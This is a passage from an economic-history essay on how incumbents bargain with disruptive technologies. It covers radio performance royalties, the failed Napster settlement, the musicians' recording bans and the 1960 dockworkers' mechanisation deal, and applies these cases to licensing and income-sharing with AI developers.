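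Timing probably explains much of this. Congress gave composers a right over public performances in 1897, before there were radio stations to oppose it. By the time recordings had any federal copyright, stations had been playing them without paying for decades and had a strong trade association.

Supporters have put forward at least seven earlier bills since 2009 to make stations pay. The current one, the American Music Fairness Act, would use a statutory licence, with the Copyright Royalty Board setting the fee. The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists, describes the terms in *The American Music Fairness Act* (2026). A qualifying station with revenue under $100,000 would pay $10 a year, and one with revenue up to $1.5 million would pay $500, or $100 if it is a public broadcaster. For larger stations, the Board's judges could consider how much airplay promotes a record.

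The bill's chances look poor. As of September 2026, neither chamber's committee had sent it to the floor, and six senators backed it, including the chairman and the senior Democrat of the subcommittee on intellectual property. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Broadcasters' allies have introduced a resolution against any new royalty in every Congress since 2007.

There is hardly any bargaining outside Congress either. ArtistDirect's *Broadcasters Push AM Radio in Cars While Fighting New Royalty Bill* (2026) reports that the NAB's president, Curtis LeGeyt, said in July that "there has been no movement" and blamed the recording industry for offering nothing except its own bill. The article also reports that the royalty bill had about a dozen co-sponsors, while an NAB-backed bill to require AM radio in new cars had 370. Both sides can probably predict from these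 numbers what Congress will do, but they still don't settle, because performers have very little to threaten stations with.

Pressure might come from abroad. Many countries pay foreign performers only if the performers' own country does the same. Houghton (2026), in *US Coalition Fights to Save $300M in EU Music Royalties*, reported in July that a European Union proposal would cost American artists $300 million a year. That would give the artists more reason to lobby, but radio stations would lose nothing.

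Stations have a fair complaint about the number of bodies they already pay. The broadcast lawyer Oxenford (2025) points out that the new royalty would come on top of fees to ASCAP, BMI and two smaller bodies, SESAC and GMR, which operate without consent decrees. A station that can't easily avoid any of the four catalogues is like the buyers in the four-publisher example, and a fifth seller would add to the total. Disputes over songs also continue. *Four Radio Groups Face ASCAP Suits Over Unlicensed Music* (Coats, 2026) reports that in June 2026 ASCAP sued four radio groups with 15 stations, saying they had played its members' music for several years without paying.

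### Collective deals for AI

An AI developer may want works from millions of owners, but it rarely needs any particular one. If a novelist holds out for a high price, the developer will leave the book out. The larger obstacle is the cost of finding and paying everyone. If it cost $50 to trace and sign up each of a million authors, a developer would spend $50 million before it paid any royalties. A collective licence would remove most of that cost. It would also help the authors, who would each get very little selling separately because their books can replace one another.

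How much they could get by bargaining together would depend on what the developer could use instead. Developers could assemble their own catalogue, as the radio stations did, from out-of-copyright books, work by writers outside the collective, newly commissioned work, and text generated by other models. If that catalogue were nearly as useful as the collective's, the collective would have to settle for a small fee. A collective that admitted only successful authors would repeat ASCAP's mistake, because developers could buy everyone else's work cheaply. Owners of hard-to-replace material, such as this week's news, could expect higher fees.

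A group of American authors or publishers that set a joint price would also risk a competition case like the one ASCAP faced. An arrangement like the 1950 decree could protect both sides. Developers could use the works from the day they asked for a licence, and a judge would set the fee if the talks failed. Owners should insist on interim payments, because developers would otherwise have little reason to finish the talks quickly.

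The performers' experience is the most relevant to people without a copyright. Radio stations have used their work for a century without having to pay them, largely because Congress didn't act before the broadcasters became powerful. Workers who want a share of the money from AI are likely to find legislators easier to persuade now than in ten years, when the industry will have more at stake and more people to defend its interests.

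The American Music Fairness Act also contains a useful rule for creators who have sold their rights. If a record company licenses a station directly, the station must send half of the royalty to SoundExchange, which collects digital royalties and pays performers their share. A similar rule in an AI licence would get money to an illustrator even if a publisher owned the pictures.

Unions can bargain collectively for workers who own nothing, since an employer that needs the whole workforce has to deal with them. But the employer's substitute for those workers is the technology, which gets better every year. A union that could win 80 for its members today may be able to win only 20 once the software can do most of the job.

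## When promises cannot be enforced: Napster

A promise to share future income is worth little to people who won't be able to collect it. In February 2001 Napster, an online service that let people copy songs from one another's computers, offered the music industry $1 billion over five years to drop its lawsuits. The record companies had several reasons to turn the offer down, including that nobody could make Napster keep its promise.

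### A deal that both sides want and cannot make

Suppose a new technology will yield 60 this year and 140 next year, for a total of 200. The group it threatens is strong now. If the group fights this year, it wins 90, the challenger keeps 70 and the fight wastes the remaining 40. By next year the technology will work without the group, which will then have no power.

Any deal that gives the group between 90 and 130 would suit both sides better than a fight. But the challenger has only 60 to pay out this year, so at least 30 has to come from next year's income. Next year, the challenger can keep all 140, and the group can't stop it. The group foresees this, so it treats the promise of 30 as worthless and fights for its 90. The challenger ends up with 70, although it would have accepted a deal that left it with 110.

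Powell gave a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let *M*₁ be what the challenger can secure by fighting this year, *M*₂ what it can secure next year, and *S* what a fight would waste. Leaving aside the discount people apply to later income, bargaining breaks down if

*M*₂ − *M*₁ > *S*

In the example, the challenger can secure 70 this year and 140 next year. This increase of 70 is more than the 40 a fight would waste, so the two sides fight. If the group kept enough power to win 30 next year, the challenger could secure only 110 then, and the increase would fall to 40, the same amount a fight would waste. The group could believe a promise of 30 because it could take that much anyway.

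The deal also becomes possible if somebody secures the 30 this year. The challenger could borrow it against next year's income and pay it into a fund that a trustee holds for the group. The lender then bears the risk of not being repaid, but it can take the technology as security. Even if the lender wanted 40 back, the challenger would end up with 100, which is better than 70. The challenger could also pay the borrowed money directly to the group, but a fund is more useful when the losses lie in the future and nobody knows yet who will suffer them.

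The speed of the shift matters too. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side keeps asking, the other keeps giving, and they never fight. Conceding a mountain pass is more dangerous because the odds jump all at once. By Powell's reckoning, if war destroys a fifth of the prize, the odds have to jump by at least 25 percentage points to cause a war.

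Better information doesn't solve this problem, and may even lead to conflict. For much of the 1930s, British ministers were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly in the hope of satisfying him. They chose war once they were fairly sure that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. The publishers and roll makers of 1908 settled after a court ruling narrowed their disagreement, but a ruling can't help when both sides already expect one of them to break the deal.

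### Why the powerful cannot bind themselves

Coase's argument about the cattle-raiser and the farmer assumes that both will keep their agreement, or that a court will make them. Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, asked whether the argument carries over to politics. If it did, rulers would choose the policies that made their countries richest and take a share of the gains. Acemoglu argues that they often don't, because their promises are unreliable. Most contracts depend on the state for enforcement, so nobody can enforce one against the people who control the state.

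A king who promises low taxes can raise them once his subjects have built their workshops, and subjects who expect this build fewer workshops. He could offer to give up the throne in return for a pension, but his former subjects could stop paying it once he left. Reputation helps somewhat, since a ruler who will deal with the same people for many years has something to lose by cheating them.

Firms can take each other to court, but settlements over new technologies often depend on a government, which can change its policy. American broadcasters accepted the 1971 cable agreement largely because it gave them exclusive rights to programmes, but the FCC abolished those rights in 1980.

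Acemoglu also describes a theory he developed with James Robinson, in which an elite blocks an efficient technology because it would reduce the elite's future political power. An elite could accept compensation if it stood to lose only money, but once it loses power it can no longer make anyone pay, so it may refuse even a generous offer. Rajan and Zingales have a similar theory about organisations, in which each group resists a useful change for fear that other groups will get richer and demand more.

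Record companies in 1999 had some power of this kind. As Picker points out, a band usually had to go through them to get its CDs into shops, whereas online it could reach its fans directly. A label that licensed its songs to a popular online service would be paid, but would also help build a service that weakened its position.

### A test with 160 students

In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) tested Acemoglu's reasoning at the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina. They paired 160 students through a computer network, one as ruler and the other as citizen, though the instructions called them only player 1 and player 2. The citizen chose an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which produced an income of 0.5 + 2*e*. The citizen also got (1 − *e*²)/2 points from leisure, which fell as effort rose. Full effort therefore gave the pair a total of 2.5 points, and no effort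 gave them 1.

The ruler could tax away all the income, or give up the power to tax in return for a payment from the citizen. Beforehand, the ruler could make promises about the tax and the citizen could make promises about the payment. Each student played one of four versions of the game, which differed only in the chance that the computer would enforce a promise.

| Promises the computer enforced | Points per pair, predicted | Points per pair, actual | How often the ruler gave up the power to tax |
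|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| The ruler's, one time in four | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| The ruler's, three times in four | 2.50 | 1.96 | 3% |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

Strong enforcement raised the pairs' joint earnings by about 30 per cent. Weak enforcement had no measurable effect, although the theory predicted a large one. Citizens whose ruler had a one-in-four chance of being held to a promise worked about as little as those whose ruler could not be held to one.

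Without enforcement, the students were also more trusting and more trustworthy than the theory assumes. In eight of the 80 rounds played this way, the ruler gave up the power to tax even though the citizen could then pay nothing, and received 0.59 points on average. Giving up power also seems to be hard even when payment is certain. In the last version, where the citizen's promise was sure to hold, the ruler should always have stepped down but did so only about half the time. Rulers earned 1.19 points on average when they stepped down and about 1.02 when they did not.

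The participants were students playing for an average of $22.50, so we can infer little about a billion-dollar dispute from the sizes of these effects. But small guarantees were also weak in an experiment by Bracht and Feltovich, described by Galiani and colleagues, in which a player could put down a deposit and would lose it by cheating. Only a large deposit persuaded the other player to invest.

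### Napster grows while the labels sue

Shawn Fanning, a student at Northeastern University in Boston, launched Napster with Sean Parker in June 1999. Users kept songs on their own computers as MP3s, compressed files small enough to send over the internet. Napster ran a directory showing who had which song, and users copied the files from each other. Neither the users nor Napster paid anything.

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) sued Napster on 6 December 1999 on behalf of the five major record companies, Universal, Sony, Warner, EMI and BMG. The interviews in *Ashes to ashes, peer to peer* (Nieva, 2013) suggest that neither side had much to offer at first. Jay Samit of EMI recalled asking Napster's founders to come back when they could explain how anyone would get paid, and said they never did. Elizabeth Brooks, Napster's head of marketing, remembered most labels as frank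 and not hostile. They feared that shops such as Tower Records would stop selling their CDs if they made a deal. Napster's managers described the lawsuit to their staff mainly as a negotiating tactic. *Napster* (Glynn and Tauber, 2009), a Stanford business school case, describes Fanning as frustrated with the talks before the courts stepped in. He wanted to settle, but the interim chief executive, Hank Barry, and the investor John Hummer kept up the brinkmanship.

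The most serious talks took place on 15 July 2000 in Sun Valley, Idaho. According to A Journal of Musical Things' *What if the major record labels had bought Napster?*, Universal, Sony and BMG discussed a deal worth hundreds of millions of dollars or, by one account, up to $2 billion. Napster wanted to split its future value equally, the labels wanted better terms, and the talks failed. Joseph Menn, who wrote a history of Napster, told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that it "could have gone either way".

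Powell's condition fits this moment quite well. Napster was growing so fast that a label signing in July would face a much stronger company when the licence came up for renewal. By Napster's own figures, it had 30 million users in September and 51 million the following February. A controlling stake would have let the labels hold Napster to its promises, which may be one reason they argued about ownership as well as fees.

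On 26 July Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered Napster to stop its users from exchanging the plaintiffs' music. Barry had told Glickman, in *Down at the Digital Crossroads*, that an order to close the service would effectively end Napster. An appeals court suspended the order two days later, so Napster kept growing for seven more months. In September a Napster lawyer complained that the major labels had rejected a joint venture (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Napster interested in compensating artists for works, it says*, 2000).

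### One label changes sides

Bertelsmann, the German company that owned BMG, formed an alliance with Napster at the end of October 2000 to build a paid service. Black (2000), in *Bertelsmann, Napster Lace Up the Gloves*, called the alliance a break with the other labels suing Napster. Bertelsmann lent Napster $85 million in all, with the right to turn the loan into shares.

Some smaller companies followed, including TVT Records, an independent label that had sued Napster in June. TVT said in HITS Daily Double's *Gott Napster* that it saw no reason to keep suing once Napster had committed to a secure service and a way of paying for music. The four remaining majors, unlike TVT, did not trust that promise.

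On 12 February 2001 the appeals court ruled that the labels would probably win. Napster relied on the Sony rule, which protects sellers of equipment with substantial lawful uses. But the judges held that Napster knew its users were swapping copyrighted songs and that the rule did not excuse the company. They told Patel to narrow her order so that the labels had to identify the songs they wanted removed.

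### The offer of $1 billion

Eight days later, Napster (2001) made public an offer it had been showing the labels for six months. The major labels would receive $150 million a year, divided according to how often users copied their files, and independent labels and artists would receive $50 million a year, for a total of $1 billion over five years. The announcement also listed songwriters among the recipients, but the breakdown set aside nothing for them.

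Napster planned to raise the money from subscriptions, which it had not yet launched. Starting that summer, users would pay $2.95 to $4.95 a month for a limited number of songs or $5.95 to $9.95 for an unlimited number. To collect $200 million a year, Napster would have needed about 1.7 million subscribers at the highest price or 5.6 million at the lowest, before paying any other costs. That was 3 to 11 per cent of its reported 50 million users. BetaNews' *Napster Offers Labels $1 Billion To Settle* (2001) reported that Napster thought a high percentage of them would pay but admitted it could not be certain.

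Sony, Warner, EMI and Universal rejected the offer the next day. Sony said $150 million a year did not make sense for an industry with annual revenues of $40 billion, and Napster had not explained how its secure system would work. EMI said it would be interested if it saw "a compelling and convincing business model". CBS News' *Napster Settlement Offer Rejected* also reported annoyance that Napster had announced the terms at a news conference. The international trade body IFPI wanted Napster to obey the court before anyone discussed licences, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

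Price was part of the problem. CDRinfo quoted an executive who compared the $200 million offer with a $40 billion CD business and objected to "all-you-can-eat music" on those terms. The offer was 0.5 per cent of the industry's revenue, so a label that expected the service to reduce CD sales by even 1 per cent would have thought it too low.

The risk of not being paid made a low offer worth even less. If a label thought the paid service had a one-in-four chance of surviving, the $1 billion offer was worth about $250 million to the industry. In Powell's model, the challenger grows strong and chooses not to pay, whereas Napster was losing in court by 2001 and might have been unable to pay. In both cases, whoever is deciding whether to sign has much the same reason to discount the offer.

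### Four obstacles besides the price

Napster could not promise to keep unlicensed songs out. Its lawyers had said that stopping the swapping would be virtually impossible, but it was now offering to have a secure system running by July. When Napster started filtering in March, users got around the filters by misspelling song and band names. In July it took the service offline to improve them. Lessig recounts in *Free Culture* that Napster told Patel it could now block 99.4 per cent of the infringing files the labels had identified. Patel replied that infringements had to come down to zero.

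Napster also could not promise to keep its users. By then people could use Gnutella, a file-sharing program with no central directory and no company behind it. *Napster's Learning Curve*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, quotes a former Napster insider who said the company had warned the labels that Gnutella and its descendants would become unstoppable if the labels put Napster out of business. The company argued that Napster and the labels together might still persuade people to pay. The warning served Napster's interests and turned out to be largely right. It also weakened Napster's offer, because users who could move so easily to a free service might do so as soon as Napster charged them.

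Several labels also had to agree, because users liked Napster for seeming to have every song, and a paid version with only BMG's catalogue would have been a poor product. Bertelsmann's rivals did not want its investment to succeed, and they sued Bertelsmann itself after Napster closed. The Los Angeles Times' *Napster lawsuits near resolution* reported in 2007 that Bertelsmann had agreed to pay Universal $60 million and EMI between $50 million and $150 million. Together with the loans, the alliance cost Bertelsmann at least $195 million, and songwriters and music publishers were still suing. Any label considering a separate deal with a later service would have noticed these losses.

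The labels were also building services of their own. Universal and Sony had a joint venture called pressplay, while Warner, EMI and BMG backed one called MusicNet. Napster signed a deal with MusicNet in June 2001, but HITS Daily Double's *Holes in the MusicNet* explained that the deal barred Napster from licensing songs directly from pressplay. A label that owns part of a rival service gains when Napster lacks songs, much as a television station gained by withholding its signal from cable. Picker asked in 2002 whether a joint refusal to license Napster would be an illegal boycott. Federal investigators were already looking into the online music business, but the Justice Department closed its inquiry in 2003 without bringing a case.

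A payment guarantee was probably necessary for a settlement but not enough by itself, though no one can say exactly how much each obstacle contributed. If Bertelsmann, which had the money, had put the whole $1 billion into a trustee's account in February 2001, there would have been no doubt about payment, and EMI might have signed. But Sony would still have thought the price too low, and Universal and Sony would still have had their own service to protect.

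### Publishers settle and Napster goes bankrupt

In September 2001 Napster settled with songwriters and music publishers, agreeing to pay $26 million for past use of their songs and $10 million as an advance on future royalties. The songwriters and publishers had less to lose by settling than the record companies did, because they had long been used to getting paid without having control under the statutory licence of 1909.

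By this time Napster had no service or income, and its owners were fighting each other. Fanning's uncle John, who had held 70 per cent of the original company, sued to remove Barry and Hummer from the board. HITS Daily Double's *Napster Squabbling Delays Bertelsmann Buy Out* reported that this derailed a Bertelsmann purchase for $15 million to $30 million. Hummer's firm had invested $13.5 million and had the right to be paid before other shareholders, who wanted to change that arrangement. Powell describes something similar inside governments, where a faction may prefer a bigger share of a smaller total if peace would reduce its power.

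In May 2002 Bertelsmann agreed to buy what was left of Napster for $8 million, and Napster filed for bankruptcy in June as part of the deal. The record labels objected. The judge blocked the sale because Napster's chief executive, who had come from Bertelsmann, was too close to the buyer, and Napster went into liquidation. Roxio, a software firm, bought the name that November and later used it for a legal music service. People who had relied on Napster's promises of future income had to share the proceeds with its other creditors.

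### How much did free copying cost?

Napster's supporters argued that it increased record sales. A July 2000 survey by Jupiter Communications found that users of music-sharing services were 45 per cent more likely than non-users to have increased their music purchases, according to HITS Daily Double. But keen music fans buy more and copy more, so the survey doesn't show what users would have bought without Napster.

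Economists have since tried to get around that difficulty, and their estimates of how much of the decline in record sales was due to file sharing range from none to all of it. In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) matched 1.75 million downloads from late 2002 with the sales of 680 albums. German users supplied many of the files, so the economists used German school holidays to isolate changes in downloading that were unrelated to how much Americans liked an album. The effect they found on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

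Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel (2006), in *Piracy on the High C's*, asked American college students about particular albums and estimated that downloading had cut their spending on hit albums released between 1999 and 2003 from $126 to $100 per student. Students were an extreme case because they had fast connections and little money.

In *Measuring the Effect of Napster on Recorded Music Sales*, Seung-Hyun Hong (2013) compared how music spending changed in households with and without internet access during the Napster period, adjusting for changes in the kind of household that had access. Hong found that file sharing explained about 20 per cent of the fall in sales, mostly through households with children aged 6 to 17. In *Testing File Sharing's Impact on Music Album Sales in Cities*, Stan Liebowitz (2008) compared American cities with different levels of internet use and concluded that file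 sharing had caused the entire decline.

On balance, this research suggests that file sharing reduced record sales, but the studies disagree considerably about how much. They cover different years and different groups of people, so not all of their results conflict. Liebowitz had to assume that internet access affected record sales mostly through file sharing. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf studied a period when copying was already common, which made the effect of small changes in it hard to detect. Listeners were also spending time and money on other things, and many had finished replacing their vinyl records with CDs.

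The labels' fears were therefore closer to the truth than the film studios' had been in 1982. Over the following years the industry lost about half its value, but most of that loss came after Napster closed, through services such as LimeWire, which a court shut down in 2010. Winning the lawsuit did not save the labels from the technology, so they had less to lose by settling than they thought.

### What streaming paid, and how the labels secured it

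Apple's iTunes store, which sold single songs for 99 cents from 2003, was the first large legal alternative. Streaming subscriptions, much closer to what Napster had proposed, came later. At an event for Napster's twentieth anniversary at the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a speaker said streaming made up 80 per cent of industry revenue in the first half of that year. The RIAA reported $14.9 billion of American streaming revenue for 2024, out of a total of $17.7 billion.

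Napster's $200 million a year would be about $350 million in 2024 prices. Even if the owners of music received only half of the streaming revenue, they would be getting about twenty times as much. The comparison is unfair to the executives of 2001, since few people then had fast home connections and nobody had a smartphone. Even with streaming, American recorded music revenue in 2024 was only about two-thirds of its 1999 level after inflation.

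The labels invested early in Spotify instead of relying on streaming companies' goodwill, so they owned part of the business whose growth might otherwise have weakened them. They also wrote protection into their licences. In *What's Past Is Prologue* (Rosenblatt, Bridy and colleagues, 2025), Gary Greenstein, a lawyer who has represented both sides, says that labels typically ask for a minimum payment, often in advance, plus a share of revenue if the service does well. When the minimum is paid in advance, the labels have that money even if the streaming company fails early.

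Greenstein also described guaranteed market shares. A label with 30 per cent of the market today might insist on at least 27 per cent of the royalty pool for the length of the contract. If its share of the market fell to 15 per cent, it would still collect 27 per cent of the pool. The clause protects the label against a loss of power, which is the problem in Powell's model. Either the service or the owners of the music that listeners have moved to must bear the cost.

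### Shares of future AI income

AI developers may offer copyright owners or workers a share of the income that AI brings in later. Anyone who receives such an offer should ask what will happen if the developer stops paying in five years. Owners lose much of their bargaining power once training is over, because a developer can't easily remove one novel from a finished model. A single licence that covers all future models gives up nearly all of that power at once. If the developer instead needed permission to train each new model, owners would lose power more slowly and could refuse to renew if it had not paid. This works only if new models still need the old works, or if new works keep coming.

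Workers are in a weaker position because an employer may never need them again. A call-centre company that is introducing AI over two years needs its staff to keep answering calls until the system is ready, so they could bargain for a great deal during that time. But if they accept a promise of 5 per cent of the savings for ten years, they will collect most of it after they have left. The company could sell the business, move the work to a subsidiary or go bankrupt, and former employees with an ordinary contract claim would wait behind secured lenders.

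The remedy is for incumbents to collect payment while they still have bargaining power. Part of the money can go into a trust before the system starts, and the trustee can hold security over the developer's assets for the rest. The trust could also hold shares in the developer, which rise in value with its success and can be sold without its cooperation. But the developer may never pay a dividend, and new share issues will reduce the trust's stake. A minimum yearly payment, as in streaming contracts, would cover some of that risk. The experiment suggests that a partial safeguard, such as a public pledge with no penalty attached, may work no better than having no safeguard.

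Governments could promise displaced workers a payment funded by a tax on AI companies, but they would face Acemoglu's problem that nobody can enforce such a promise. Parliament could repeal the payment a year after passing it, and workers who have lost their jobs may also have lost the unions that would defend it. Money already in individual accounts is harder to take back than money that has to be approved in each annual budget. A benefit that most voters receive should also last longer than one for a few trades.

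A developer that intends to keep its promise to share income may still be unable to pay. If customers can switch to a free model whose maker has made no such promise, the developer will be at a disadvantage, as Napster would have been against Gnutella. Owners and workers would do better with a charge on every AI service sold in the country, although it would not cover models that people download and run on their own computers.

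## How musicians and dockworkers won payment for work lost to machines

The film studios and record companies could at least sue over copyright. American theatre musicians and Pacific Coast dockworkers owned nothing that the new machines used, so they could only refuse to work. Refusing won them money as long as someone still needed their labour, but very little after that.

### Theatre orchestras and the robot advertisements

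Silent films needed live music. *The Musicians and Petrillo* (Leiter, 1953) reports that 22,000 musicians played in American theatre pits in 1926, nearly a fifth of the membership of their union, the American Federation of Musicians (AFM). That year Warner Brothers introduced the Vitaphone, which played a disc of recorded music in time with the film. An orchestra of fifteen players at $60 a week cost a theatre $46,800 a year. Sound equipment for a large house cost $15,000 at most, so it paid for itself within about four months, ignoring running costs.

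Theatres employed fewer than 14,000 musicians by 1930 and 4,100 by 1934. The Depression explains part of the fall, but even a prosperous theatre had little reason to bring its orchestra back. Joseph Weber, the union's president, admitted in 1931 that the AFM could no longer strike effectively, because no theatre would have to close if its musicians walked out. Owners paid to end some unexpired contracts early, but the musicians got little else from them.

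The union's one possible source of pressure was that sound films still needed musicians to record their music. Some AFM branches, including St. Louis, wanted members to refuse this work, which only about 200 players did, at around $500 a week. Weber opposed a refusal because he feared that the studios would offer these players annual salaries to leave the union, and the conventions of 1928 and 1929 backed him.

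The AFM appealed to the public instead. It bought advertising space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines. One advertisement, described in TIME's *Weber v. Robots*, showed a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept. More than three million people sent in coupons to join its Music Defense League, which was free and committed them to nothing. The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years. According to the trade paper Exhibitors Herald World (1929), the money came from a fund paid into by theatre musicians, the same people who were losing their jobs. Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the losses a little, but theatre owners cared more about costs than about the public's stated preferences.

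### The recording ban of 1942

James Petrillo, who became the AFM's president in 1940, thought musicians differed from other workers replaced by machines. *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016) quotes him as saying that the coachman didn't build the automobile, but the musician made the record that put him out of a job. The argument was partly moral, but it also showed the union's best source of pressure, since record companies needed musicians for every new song.

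Earlier attempts to use that pressure had failed. The union had tried to restrict some records to home use, but the courts would not enforce the restriction against radio stations. Petrillo had also stopped recording in Chicago for 18 months in 1937 and 1938, which cost his members there a quarter of a million dollars in wages.

A national ban was more likely to succeed than the one Weber had rejected. By the end of 1942, Petrillo had brought the last important non-union players into the AFM, including the Boston Symphony Orchestra. Musicians who broke the ban risked expulsion, which would shut them out of the unionised hotels and clubs where most professionals earned their living. To hire them, a record company would have had to pay enough to make up for that lost work.

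Members of the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) stopped recording on 1 August 1942. In a Gallup poll, 73 per cent of the public wanted the government to take legal action. The Justice Department tried to end the ban in court, but the courts treated it as a labour dispute and refused to stop it. In February 1943 the union asked for a fee on every record to finance a fund that would create work for musicians. The record companies objected to paying for people they had never employed.

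The record companies could wait at first because they had stockpiled recordings before the ban. The war had also cut imports of shellac, the resin used to make records, so they could not have pressed many more discs anyway.

Decca signed in September 1943. Mars describes it as a smaller company that could not stockpile enough material to survive a long ban, although TIME credited it at the time with half of all American records. The reason Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another fourteen months is clearer. The fee was cheap for a record company, but both belonged to the same groups as the CBS and NBC radio networks, and their owners feared it would set an expensive precedent by leading the union to demand a similar payment from radio.

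Once Decca had signed, the two large companies still holding out lost business by waiting. The government raised the shellac quotas, Decca recorded almost all the new songs, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor and also signed with Decca. In October 1944 President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to end the ban. Petrillo refused, partly because he would not give the last two companies better terms than the others had accepted. Doing so would have left companies with no reason to sign early in the next dispute. Both companies gave in that November, 27 months after the ban began.

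### Who got the musicians' money

The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one. About 600 companies eventually paid it. By the end of 1947 the union had collected around $4.5 million, as much as theatre musicians had earned in about five weeks of 1929.

The union spent the money on free concerts in schools, veterans' hospitals and parks. In the first round, each local branch received $10.43 per member, though the three largest received less for most of their members. The branches hired their own members to play. The fund paid for roughly 450,000 engagements, at about $10 each.

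Musicians could be paid from the fund without showing that they had lost a post. A violinist who had left a theatre in 1930 and become a clerk would have received something only if he was still in the union and his branch picked him for a concert. Because the fund divided the money by membership, much of it went to part-time players. By one 1947 estimate, only 32,400 of the AFM's 216,000 members made their living from music alone.

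Musicians who made records had given up their recording fees for 27 months and received no special share. Jay Berliner, a session player who took their side, describes their anger in Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016). He argues that the union was at war with its own recording musicians, and that many members saw the fund as a way for Petrillo to buy votes. In 1961, after a group of Los Angeles players had sued and set up a rival union, the AFM conceded much of the recording musicians' case by agreeing that half of the record companies' payments should go to the musicians who had made the records.

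### A law against union-run funds

Congress disliked letting unions collect money from employers and spend it as they chose. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 made it a crime for an employer to pay a representative of its employees. The Act allowed welfare funds that employers and unions ran together, but only to benefit the paying companies' own employees and their families. Most of the musicians the fund hired had never worked for a record company.

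The companies stopped paying at the end of 1947, and AFM members stopped recording the next day. This second ban put less pressure on the large companies than the first. They had stockpiled so many recordings that Leiter thinks they would have lost money if the ban had ended immediately. Foreign and bootleg records were also reaching the shops.

This time the companies' representatives told Congress that they were willing to keep paying, and the main obstacle was finding a lawful way to do it. The two sides' solution was an independent trust. The record companies chose the first trustee, the AFM approved him, and the Secretary of Labor would choose his successors. The trustee had to hire instrumental musicians for free public concerts, whether or not they belonged to the union, and act only in the public interest. The first trustee, Samuel Rosenbaum, was a lawyer who had previously negotiated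 against the AFM on behalf of radio stations. The Attorney General and Senator Taft, who co-wrote the Act, approved the plan, and recording resumed on 14 December 1948.

Shareholders of the record companies later sued, arguing that the trustee was really the union's representative. A federal district court rejected the claim in *Shapiro v. Rosenbaum* (1959). By then the companies had paid in more than $23 million over ten years. The trustee had made 1.35 million payments to musicians, averaging about $12, and had spent about $1.3 million on administration. Union branches suggested concerts, but he approved each one and posted a cheque to every player, so no money passed through the union.

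### The dockworkers sell their rules

On the Pacific Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU), led by Harry Bridges, had spent the years since a 1934 strike building up rules that protected jobs. For many kinds of cargo, the load a ship's crane lifted could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Dockworkers had to move goods that arrived on a pallet onto another pallet before loading them. Each ship's hold had eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked.

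According to *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (Keesling, 1979), the union informally decided in 1957 to let employers buy out these rules. Its leaders knew that lorries and railways were taking coastal cargo, and feared that if they resisted, the government might impose a worse settlement.

The two sides first reached a trial agreement in 1959. The employers, who bargained together as the Pacific Maritime Association, would pay $1.5 million into a fund over a year. In return they could bring in labour-saving machines, but could not cut the size of work gangs until there was a permanent deal.

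For years the employers had offered to share the gains from mechanisation. In May 1960 they instead offered a guaranteed wage in exchange for a free hand. The union liked the new approach, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) reports that the parties could not agree on what the employers were buying or how much it should cost. They settled in October. A fixed price had one clear advantage over sharing the gains, because nobody had to measure the gains. The employers tried to measure productivity from 1960 to 1963 but gave up because the results were statistically unreliable.

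The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers use machines, set heavier loads within safe limits and stop hiring unnecessary men. In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund run by trustees from both sides. With the original $1.5 million, the total was $29 million, or about $1,800 for each of the roughly 16,000 registered dockworkers.

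The agreement ruled out layoffs caused by mechanisation and guaranteed a minimum weekly income if the changes reduced a man's hours, but not if slow trade did. It also paid for early retirement, with a bonus of $7,920, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. If the $5 million a year ran short, benefits would fall in proportion, so the men bore the risk that machines would displace more of them than expected.

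### What the employers gained

FoundSF puts the industry's savings during the first agreement at about $200 million. Keesling's yearly figures give a lower estimate of about $130 million by mid-1966, based on what the extra labour would have cost if the men had handled the same cargo at 1960 speeds and at each later year's hourly cost. This estimate leaves out the value of getting ships back to sea sooner. The fund therefore cost the employers roughly between a seventh and a quarter of what they saved.

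| Year | Tons handled per hour | Hours worked, million | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.84 | 23.8 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 1.17 | 26.7 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 2.01 | 19.7 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 4.70 | 12.0 | $3.31 |

The savings estimates assume that pay would have risen just as fast without the agreement. Between 1960 and 1966 hourly labour costs rose slightly faster than output per hour, so employers paid no less to move a ton. That cost fell later, with the shipping container.

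Employers got some of the early rise in output from heavier loads and smaller gangs rather than machines, and by 1963 Bridges was demanding that they buy machines to ease the strain on his members. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) recounts that in June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the companies to provide more forklifts and winches, an odd result for an agreement meant to overcome resistance to machinery.

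Registered dockworkers on the Pacific Coast fell by 10 per cent between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381. On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, where employers and another union fought over gang sizes for much of the decade, registrations fell by 35 per cent. Atlantic dockworkers got a comparable bargain in 1968, accepting mechanisation in return for extensive benefits. Comparing the two declines makes the Pacific agreement look more effective than it was, because growing trade with Asia brought the western ports more work, and Pacific Coast cargo roughly doubled in ten years. Without that growth, employers would have found the no-layoff promise much harder to keep.

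### The men the agreement left out

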